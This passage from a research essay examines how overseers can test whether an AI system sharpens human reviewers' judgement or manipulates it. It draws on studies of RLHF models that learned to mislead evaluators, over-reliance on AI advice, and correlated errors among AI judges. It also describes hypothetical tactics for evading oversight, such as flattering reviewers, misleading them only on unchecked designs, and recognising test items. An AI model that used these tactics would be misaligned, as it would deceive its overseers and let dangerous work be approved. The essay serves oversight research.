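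These results assume that the person also acts optimally, and real people don't. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which someone chooses between two options for a computer command. The worse option is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which option is better. The person's chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its expected value, so they make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value.

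With the manual, they choose correctly 73 per cent of the time when the better option is worth 1, and almost always when it is worth 7. Their average result is 3.86. With the summary, they expect the better option to be worth 4, so they choose it 98 per cent of the time and average 3.93. The assistant therefore does slightly better by hiding the exact values.

This result depends on a particular model of human error, which Emmons and colleagues didn't test on people. But it fits common experience, since people often find a summary more useful than a 300-page report. If overseers treated every omission as manipulation, they would reject good summaries as well as bad ones.

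In a more troubling example, an assistant tries to learn which of two kinds of computer someone prefers. Both available machines are the same kind, so the assistant makes one look like the other kind and watches which one the person picks. It uses the answer to serve them better later, but it has still deceived them about what they were choosing. Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant no longer needs to do this if it and the person can communicate freely in both directions.

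They also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the person chose almost at random, it was best to hide four of the five, in effect making the choice for them. As the person got better at choosing, hiding products lost more useful information. In the office, a well-meaning AI system would decide more for the reviewers the more exhausted they were, so their approval would be least useful as a check when they most needed one.

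An AI system whose only goal was approval might also shorten a stress-test report, by leaving out the crack. The omission alone doesn't show whether the system shares the reviewers' goals. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they are withholding something and let people override the decision.

### Can tampering be harmless?

In a discussion of ARC's work on the vault, a reader asked whether tampering might be benign if it didn't affect people's sanity and they could never tell the tampered result from a genuine one. The reader suggested that protecting people's sanity and keeping some sensors in reserve might be easier than solving ELK in general.

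ARC replied that this was in some sense exactly what it wanted, which was why it would be satisfied with an AI that answered only fairly simple questions about the world. But it said some sensor tampering would still matter, because there would have to be real, happy people working out what to do, in conditions they believed would help them find the answer, and not just cameras showing such people. The reader also asked whether those people, if nothing had corrupted them, could keep adding sensors until the difference between fooling every sensor and being honest was no longer a problem.

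The exchange separates tampering with what people see from damage to the people themselves. Someone could eventually notice most tampering in an engineering office, since a flawed bridge may fall down. The more difficult condition is that the people remain sane. Reviewers who have come to depend on the AI system's praise may sincerely believe that their working conditions are ideal, so their belief is not enough to show that they haven't been corrupted.

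In his 2026 account of ARC's research, Winer writes that the best current plans for an AI's alignment target combine deferring to its user's future self with deferring to the AI's own guess about some idealised future self. He hopes for an AI that keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world according to their current preferences, and leaves harder questions to their future self. He thinks this requires decoupled feedback, because the AI should make the world better by the user's eventual judgement without steering that judgement in its own favour. He suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, ARC could use them to train a model to defer in either way. But ARC hasn't yet worked out how, and Winer doesn't expect it to be able to test such techniques for years.

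## Which experiments can tell better judgement from misplaced confidence?

Overseers can check whether their judgement has improved without waiting for such techniques. They can review designs whose soundness someone has established independently of the overseers, for instance by loading a prototype until it breaks. Unlike agreement between reviewers, these known-answer items show whether the verdicts are right.

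The improved and misled teams gave identical patterns of verdicts, but a short test would tell them apart. Each reviewer would judge 40 designs already known to be sound or flawed, with 20 of each. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time should get about 36 right, and one who follows coin-toss notes should get about 20. If the pass mark were 30, the first would fail by chance only once or twice in a thousand tests, and the second would pass by chance about as rarely.

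Smaller changes are harder to detect. Overseers would need about 200 verdicts from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. They should also score sound and flawed designs separately, because a reviewer who has started to pass everything will still be right about 20 of 40 designs if half of them are sound. They should also ask reviewers how sure they are of each verdict. If reviewers who say they are 90 per cent sure are right only 60 per cent of the time, their confidence is misplaced.

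### Approval can rise without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used known answers to check reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This standard method trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

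They trained one version of the question-answering model using people's ratings of arguments for this task, and another using general ratings of chatbots. They rewarded the program-writing model when its code passed two very simple tests, because the students tended to check programs with simple tests of their own.

| What the model learned from | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
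|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings for this task (questions) | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| General chatbot ratings (questions) | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Simple tests (programs) | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct after training. Each question had two possible answers, so evaluators with an error rate of 58.5 per cent would have done better by guessing.

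The same people judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which, and most of them made more errors on the later ones. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra errors weren't due to laziness. The training had made the work harder to assess. The question-answering model produced more convincing false evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read but better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, a program from the later model passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

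Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded them for being correct instead, they became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people much less often. A type of probe that detects deliberately planted sabotage did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead without anyone intending it. An overseer who relied on that probe could therefore have missed the problem, and the evaluators' verdicts alone would have looked like progress.

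The models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators had little time. But the experiment shows why a rise in approval needs a separate check, even if nobody has done anything to change how the evaluators judge.

### Help that works only when the AI is right

AI assistance can also raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose Ana judges 70 per cent of designs correctly on her own, and the AI system's notes are right on 80 per cent. If she copies the notes, her accuracy will rise to 80 per cent. Finding out whether her own judgement has improved requires looking separately at the designs where the notes are right and those where they are wrong. If she is copying, she will get all of the first group right and all of the second group wrong.

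Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, made this comparison in a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. They collected 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models, each with an accuracy label from high-quality human raters. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, while individual paid participants judged 75.1 per cent correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the participants was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

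Jain and colleagues then assigned participants to ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help. The others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, and one group saw an argument for each side. On the 280 difficult sentences, only the search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy, from about 69 to 73 per cent.

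This help raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI's verdict was right. Where the AI was wrong, participants did about as well with the evidence (64.0 per cent) as without it (61.5 per cent). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84 to 86 per cent accuracy where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong, which is how Jain and colleagues define over-reliance. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning had the same effect. The arguments for both sides didn't cause over-reliance, but they also didn't improve accuracy where the AI was right.

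When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of participants again, practice had raised their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were alone. Overseers would therefore need to repeat any test of an AI system's help as reviewers gain experience.

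Later research has found a similar pattern in other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used 1,886 items on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. On items where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 per cent. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right and 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

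Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones and asking people to answer those that were hard for the AI. This helped with reading and search questions but not with any of the three deception datasets. They suspect that the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. This result is discouraging because overseers may need help most when an AI is trying to deceive them.

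AI assistance can make people more accurate overall even when some of its advice is wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI to help them review default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and they gained more accuracy from its correct recommendations than they lost by accepting some of the wrong ones.

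### More confident but no more accurate

An AI that is always wrong can be just as persuasive as one that is always right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model and could change their answers. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

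In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the last question, the model persuaded 95 per cent of those it had always advised correctly, 80 per cent of those it had advised correctly half the time, and 61 per cent of those it had always misled. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the model persuaded about the same share of them whatever its record (90, 88 and 89 per cent, in the same order).

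The last question in the first experiment was a good example of misplaced confidence. The students' average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent after the conversation, while the proportion who were right fell from 51 to 47 per cent. Without an answer key, an overseer might have concluded that the conversations had cleared up the students' doubts.

Feedback protected students from a bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to one that had earned their trust. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the questions with the model and received feedback, it persuaded 21 per cent of those it had always misled until then, but 67 per cent of those it had always advised correctly. An AI system could exploit this by advising reviewers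 correctly on items with known answers and misleading them later.

People were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the model had a track record, it persuaded people who disagreed with it 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. The students felt confident about these questions, and Jones and colleagues think people may need some knowledge of a subject to notice a false argument. Across all their experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

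The students also couldn't tell why the model was wrong. On average, those it had consistently misled in the first experiment rated the explanation that it had made mistakes 5.7 out of 7, and the explanation that someone had told it to mislead them 5.9. Known-answer items can likewise show that an AI system has made its reviewers less accurate, but not whether it manipulated them or made an honest mistake.

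Research on political persuasion usually can't compare people's opinions with an answer key, but it can check the AI's claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a model told to use made-up information produced more inaccurate claims than one with ordinary instructions to use information, but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and its conversations contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims. These results measure how accurate the AI was, not whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

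Asking people why they changed their minds isn't enough. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations with AI that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, people who changed their minds overwhelmingly credited facts, evidence and logic. That's reassuring when the facts are true, but one of Wen and colleagues' evaluators cited statistics that the model had made up as the reason for accepting an answer.

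### Did the judge change or the object?

Psychologists have a similar problem when people rate themselves before and after a treatment. A different rating may mean that the person's condition has changed, or that they now use the scale differently.

In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) trace the term "response shift" to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues. After a programme meant to make people less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, although interviews suggested that the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues proposed that the programme had changed the participants' idea of what counted as dogmatic. Similarly, if an AI system taught Ana to notice finer cracks, she might give the same design a lower score than before, or decide that she had never been very good at her job.

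In 1999, Sprangers and Schwartz distinguished three causes of response shift. With recalibration, people's standards change. Someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after experiencing the severe pain of a kidney stone. With reprioritisation, people change how much weight they give to parts of what they are rating, as Ana would if she started to care more about safety than cost. With reconceptualisation, they change their idea of what they are rating, as she would if she decided that a "sound" design must also be easy to repair.

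Response shift seems to be fairly common. *Response shifting* synthesises 14 qualitative studies of patients, and in ten of them the researchers interpreted some findings as recalibration. Psychologists have several ways to detect response shift, and each has a known weakness.

**Re-rating the past.** In a "then-test", people rate themselves after a treatment and then immediately rate how they were before it. This is meant to make them use the same standard for both ratings. Suppose Ana rates her skill at finding cracks at 7 out of 10 before some tutoring and 6 afterwards, but now rates her earlier skill at only 3. Her ordinary ratings suggest she got 1 point worse. The calculation used in *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a study of patients after brain surgery, gives an improvement of 3 points in her skill (6 − 3) and a shift of −4 points in her standard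 (3 − 7).

There is some evidence that the retrospective pretest works. In *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, Nakonezny and Rodgers found that it agreed better with an objective measure of change than ordinary before-and-after ratings did. But the method depends on people remembering their past accurately and rating past and present by the same standard.

*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) tested these assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered. The patients' reasoning generally differed more between the two ratings they gave on the same day than between ratings about six weeks apart. One woman defined tiredness as a loss of energy when rating her current state and as being "out of balance" when rating her earlier one. Only 60 of the 162 re-ratings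 referred to the same period as the original rating and described the patient's condition in a similar way.

The method has another problem when the treatment might be manipulation. If an AI system persuaded Ana that most cracks are harmless, she might also conclude that she used to be a poor judge of cracks and give her earlier self a 3. The calculation would then show the same 3-point improvement.

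A test of **measurement invariance** checks whether a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way at different times. Suppose reviewers score designs for strength, finish and ease of repair. In a simple model, each score is *a* + *bq*, where *q* is the design's overall quality and each of the three scores has its own *a* and *b*. The test checks whether these values have changed. If a typical design used to get 6 on all three but now gets 4 for ease of repair and 6 on the others, the 4 doesn't fit the old pattern, and the reviewers may have become stricter about repairs.

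The designs may also have become harder to repair, so the test can detect a change without identifying its cause. It can also miss a change in standards if every score moves together. For example, if flattery raises all three scores from 6 to 8, the result looks the same as if the designs had improved.

**Using fixed examples.** Gary King and colleagues popularised anchoring vignettes in 2004, mainly to compare people in different countries who may use the same survey scale differently. Everyone rates their own situation and short descriptions of the same imaginary cases. The reviewers could rate three written descriptions of designs. Suppose Ana gives these 3, 5 and 8 before tutoring and 2, 4 and 6 afterwards. If she gives one real design a 5 before tutoring and another a 6 afterwards, the scores differ by only one point, but the first design is level with the middle example and the second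 is level with the best.

This method assumes that people understand the examples the same way each time and apply the same standard to them as to the real cases. The second assumption could easily fail if the AI system flatters Ana, because she might become more generous to its designs without changing how she rates imaginary ones.

All three methods are designed to detect a change in how someone judges, but not to determine whether the new way is better. Ana's standards might become stricter because she learned about metal fatigue or because someone told her a false story about a collapsed bridge.

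### Judging the same design twice

An engineer can re-examine last year's design because it is still on file, whereas a patient can't feel last year's pain again. Ana can judge the design a second time without seeing her earlier verdict. If the two verdicts differ, the difference can't be due to a change in the design.

This also reduces the testing needed to find out whether she has improved. Suppose she judges 100 old designs again and changes her verdict on 20. She is either right both times or wrong both times on the other 80, so they don't affect the change in her accuracy, and engineers need to test only the 20. If her new verdict is right on 15 of them and her old one on 5, her accuracy on the 100 designs has risen by 10 percentage points, whether it started at 60 or 80 per cent. If her changes were no better than coin tosses, she would get at least 15 right only about 2 per cent of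 the time.

People also change their verdicts for no particular reason, and judging something once can affect how they judge it later. In *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989), rating their own communication skills before a training course changed the ratings that hospital employees gave afterwards. A comparison group that judges the old designs twice without any help would show how much verdicts change anyway.

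### An experiment for the office

The following experiment combines these methods to separate the effects of a healthier, quieter working life from the effects of talking to the AI system about the designs. Nobody appears to have tried it, but its structure resembles the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, which varied the adviser's record, feedback and conversation independently.

1. Every reviewer judges a set of old designs and says how confident they are in each verdict.
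2. The organisers choose half of the reviewers at random to receive the sleep schedule and protection from interruptions. In a separate random draw, they choose half to discuss new designs with the AI system. This creates four groups: rest only, discussion only, both and neither.
3. All the reviewers judge the same new designs. Some of these are known-answer items, with a mixture of sound and flawed designs by the AI system and by other engineers. Neither the reviewers nor the AI system knows which ones they are.
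4. The reviewers judge the old designs again, without the AI system's help or a record of their earlier verdicts.
5. Engineers test the old designs on which anyone's verdict has changed, without knowing which verdict came first.

Random selection prevents the AI system from helping reviewers sleep only when that would benefit its own designs. It should also make the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the help they received.

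| Result on known-answer designs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rested reviewers pass more sound designs and fewer flawed ones | Rest has improved their judgement |
| Reviewers who talked to the AI system pass more of both | It has made them more lenient |
| They become more confident but no more accurate | Their extra confidence is misplaced |
| They do better where the AI system is right and worse where it is wrong | They are relying on its verdicts too much |
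| They do better even where it is wrong | The discussion has helped them judge for themselves |
| Wrong advice does less harm to rested reviewers | Rest helps them notice bad advice |
| Rested reviewers become more lenient only towards the AI system's designs | They may be grateful to it, or biased in its favour for another reason |

Without separate random draws for rest and discussion, their effects would be hard to tell apart. Suppose that on designs where the AI system is wrong, talking to it reduces tired reviewers' accuracy from 70 to 40 per cent, but rested reviewers' accuracy only from 80 to 70 per cent. Rest then cuts the loss from 30 points to 10. If the AI system gave tired reviewers both rest and discussion, their accuracy would stay at 70 per cent, and overseers might conclude that neither had any effect.

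Measuring such an interaction requires many reviewers. To detect a difference between how advice affects rested and tired reviewers, a study needs about four times as many people as it would to detect an average effect of the same size. Verdicts from the same reviewer also tend to be similar, so 40 verdicts from each of 50 people provide less information than one verdict from each of 2,000 people.

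The organisers would ideally recruit working engineers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, cautions that studies of lay people and crowd workers may not reflect how specialists use AI. The organisers would also have to keep misleading advice away from real decisions. Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study involved some deception and gave them the right answers afterwards. The office could take a similar precaution by using designs that nobody is about to build.

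The second round of old designs would help distinguish a lasting improvement from dependence on the AI system. If Ana judges new designs well with its help but is no better at judging old ones alone, it may have given her useful information without making her a better judge. If she is worse at judging old ones alone, she may have lost some of her skill. Another test a few months later would show whether any improvement lasted.

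### When there is no answer key

Test items with known answers work best for tasks where people need the least help. Engineers can load a bracket until it snaps, but they can't wait a century to learn whether a bridge will last that long. They could use old designs whose outcomes are known, or hide flaws in sound designs, but these test cases may be easier to judge than the AI system's most advanced work. Reviewers who get better at judging the test cases may therefore still misjudge that work.

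The answer key may also come from people. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, careful human raters supplied the accuracy labels, which is reasonable for fact-checking. But if an AI system had influenced the people who produced the answer key, a reviewer misled in the same way could get a perfect score.

Questions about values are harder still. In a blog post about the same research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that human input will remain necessary because people are the source of information about human values. A reader objected that people's answers vary with context and can depend on what they have recently read or how someone frames an argument. Bridgers and colleagues replied that people can be wrong about their own values when they are rushed or poorly informed, but that an action nobody would endorse even under the best conditions can't be in line with human values. They suggested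 careful deliberation, possibly with AI help.

The reader thought it would be better for an AI to learn a notion of human values that allowed for people's inconsistency. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know, without asking people, that the AI had learned the right one. Neither approach provides correct answers that are independent of human judgement. If an AI system persuades a committee to care less about privacy, researchers can measure the change, but they can't score the new opinion as right or wrong.

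An AI system could also mislead reviewers only about the designs that aren't checked. Even if it can't tell which designs have known answers, a small test could miss occasional manipulation. If the system misleads reviewers about 1 design in 20, chosen at random, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of 40 known-answer designs is affected. At 1 in 200, the chance is 82 per cent. Even that lower rate could be enough to get a dangerous design approved.

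### When the AI recognises the test

AI systems are getting better at noticing tests. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested, or something similar, in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but said that its tests urgently needed to be more realistic. In a later post about how models reason about their situation, OpenAI wrote that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

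Newer models raise the same concern. In September 2026, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in all settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. The card also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it.

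In the office, an AI system might detect that the known-answer designs are older, have tidier drawings or contain unusually obvious flaws. It could then give excellent advice about those and misleading advice about the rest. The reviewers would score 36 out of 40, and their trust in the system would seem justified.

To make test items harder for the AI system to recognise, the organisers could let reviewers judge all of its real designs, then select some at random and test prototypes of them. The system couldn't know in advance which designs would be selected, but it could still guess which kinds are too expensive or too slow to test. It might also behave well for as long as it believed that any testing was likely.

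If the AI system recognised the experiment, this would affect some results more than others. Sleep should help reviewers in much the same way regardless, but the system can give them honest advice during the experiment and change that advice later. A good result would therefore be stronger evidence for continuing the sleep schedule than for continuing the conversations with the system.

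## Can people get AI help and still provide an independent check?

An AI's advice about designs is harder to test than a sleep schedule, but overseers may still want it because good advice can make a reviewer much more accurate. Advice can also make reviewers' judgments more alike, so a panel may provide fewer independent checks even if each reviewer judges better.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge 70 per cent of designs correctly, with independent errors, and the company follows their majority verdict. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Now suppose they confer first and all report the majority view. Each person's report is then right 78.4 per cent of the time and they never disagree, but the panel's verdict is no more accurate than before.

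The company has also lost a useful warning. When the reviewers reported separately, they were unanimous on 37 per cent of designs and right about 93 per cent of those. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 70 per cent of the time, so a split vote marked the designs most worth testing. After they confer, every vote is unanimous, so the three votes amount to a single check.

Letting reviewers rest avoids this problem. If rest raises the accuracy of each of three reviewers to 90 per cent and their errors stay independent, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), and split votes still show which designs are doubtful.

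People who confer do more than count votes. If the reviewers could always recognise who was right, they would go wrong only when all three had been wrong to begin with, and would be right 97.3 per cent of the time, but if they always followed the most talkative colleague, they would be back at 70 per cent. Experiments are needed to find out which is closer to what happens.

### What happens when people compare answers

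In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds they saw everyone's earlier answers, only the average, or nothing.

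After students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much more similar, but the error of the group's combined estimate didn't fall significantly. The correct answer also tended to end up further from the middle of the group's answers and nearer the edge. The students still became more confident. Anyone who asked such a group for advice would have heard twelve similar, confident answers and probably trusted them too much.

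The individual students may still have benefited. The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a bracket can hold 100 kilograms, and three reviewers estimate 80, 100 and 150. Their average estimate is 110, so the group's squared error is 100, while the members' average squared error is 967. If all three change their estimates to 110, the members' average squared error falls to 100 and the group's stays at 100. The reviewers are more accurate on average, but none of them gives the right answer any more, and the disagreement that would have revealed their uncertainty is gone.

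Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that a reanalysis of the Zurich data found that individual error did fall. The dissertation also reports a larger experiment, published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017, in which groups improved too. In that experiment, 1,040 people in networks of 40 estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. They saw their network neighbours' average answer and revised their own twice.

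In half of the networks, everyone had the same number of connections. The spread of answers in these networks shrank by 43 per cent, yet the error of the group's average fell by 10 per cent and the average individual error by 23 per cent. People whose first answers were accurate tended to change them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. In the remaining networks, one person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group moved towards that person's answer whether or not this made the group more accurate.

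Becker thinks the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the groups. That may be part of the explanation, but later work suggests that the groups' first answers also matter. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed data from 2,885 people and found that the effect of a central person depends on how the first answers are distributed. According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), free discussion tends to make some people influential even when nobody plans it, which sometimes helps and sometimes harms. The effect is steadier when people exchange only numbers.

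An office that tests its reviewers one at a time could easily misread these results. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed 2,236 trials from six papers and found that individuals usually became more accurate after communicating, often even when the group's combined answer got worse. Known-answer items could therefore show that Ana, Ben and Cleo had each improved even though the panel's combined answers had become less accurate. The office would also need to score the panel's joint verdict and count how often all three reviewers are wrong on the same item.

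Participants in the experiments gave numerical estimates rather than verdicts, and none had a reason to mislead the others. An AI helper that advises everyone on a panel resembles the well-connected person in Becker's networks, but it may have a reason to mislead the panel.

### One helper for everyone

Suppose a helper is right about 90 per cent of designs. Each reviewer separately follows its advice 80 per cent of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Each reviewer is then right 94 per cent of the time when the helper is right (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) and 14 per cent of the time when it is wrong (0.2 × 0.7), which averages to 86 per cent across all designs.

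| Panel of three | Each reviewer is right | The majority is right | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70% | 78.4% | 2.7% |
| Confer and report the majority view | 78.4% | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| One helper advises everyone | 86% | 89.6% | 6.4% |
| Each has a different helper, with independent errors | 86% | 94.7% | 0.3% |
| Rest, with no other help | 90% | 97.2% | 0.1% |

The shared helper makes the panel much more accurate, but it more than doubles the share of designs on which all three reviewers are wrong. Adding reviewers wouldn't solve this, because the panel's accuracy settles at 90 per cent as it grows, the same as the helper's.

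For many purposes this is a good trade, since a company would rather have 10 wrong verdicts in 100 than 22. It is much less attractive if the helper can choose which cases to get wrong. A helper that gives bad advice only about dangerous designs could have an excellent overall record and still get most of those designs approved.

There is little evidence yet on whether shared AI tools have made people's mistakes more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this effect in 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards AI forecasts, but their movement towards the eventual outcome explained this. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is weak evidence that AI had no influence. The site's forecasters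 were also much more accurate than the AI models, so they had little reason to copy them.

### Do different helpers make different mistakes?

Giving each reviewer a different helper works very well in the table, which assumes that the helpers' errors are independent. But Spiro also compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

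*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models often agree just because both are right, so CAPA adjusts for accuracy. It is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *o* is how often the models agree and *e* is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82 per cent. If they agree on 91 per cent, CAPA is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than independent errors would produce, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so it also reflects whether two models make the same mistake or different ones.

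They used it to study nine AI judges that marked other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67 per cent of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions with known answers, the smaller Qwen model got 41 per cent right and the Llama model 51 per cent. A helper that resembles the AI system under review may therefore be too generous to that system's designs, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

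Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They caution that most of their results are correlations and that they had to rely on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for accurate models. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

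Shared mistakes can make a panel of models worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option could win the vote even when other models were right.

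How much would it help to choose models from different families? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, answer this with a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two helpers each pass 20 per cent of flawed designs. If their errors are independent, 4 per cent of flawed designs get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, that share is 9.8 per cent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the share from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both helpers, so that each passes only 15 per cent, lowers it from 9.8 to 6.8 per cent.

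Those two correlations come from their tests of 15 open models, in which they read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When they read the models another way, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. So a company that accepts less accurate models to get variety could easily end up with more shared mistakes.

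These figures measure honest errors. Variety may help more against deliberate manipulation, because a helper from another developer has no obvious reason to support the deception. Varying the kind of help may be better still. For example, Ana could use a language model, Ben could use a physical simulation, and Cleo could work with a colleague who tests prototypes.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They give two checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". One of the claims must be false, so if both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true one too. The test reveals those 6 errors but misses the other 4, in which the checkers consistently believe the wrong thing. It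 could catch reviewers who have started to approve whatever they read, but not people who sincerely believe a false story about a weld, because they would contradict themselves no more often than people who know the truth.

### Why take the risk?

Independence helps little if none of the reviewers can judge the work. If three independent reviewers are each right 55 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 57 per cent of the time. It would take about 160 such reviewers to match one who is right 90 per cent of the time. If AI systems produce designs that engineers can hardly evaluate without help, refusing all AI help would leave the company with almost no oversight, even if it had many independent reviewers.

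In *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden says he expects AI to have a large effect on how people form beliefs, and he thinks people can still influence whether it helps them reason well or persuades them of falsehoods. If he is right, keeping overseers away from AI could also do harm. They would have to evaluate increasingly difficult work with older reasoning tools, while anyone trying to persuade them had better ones.

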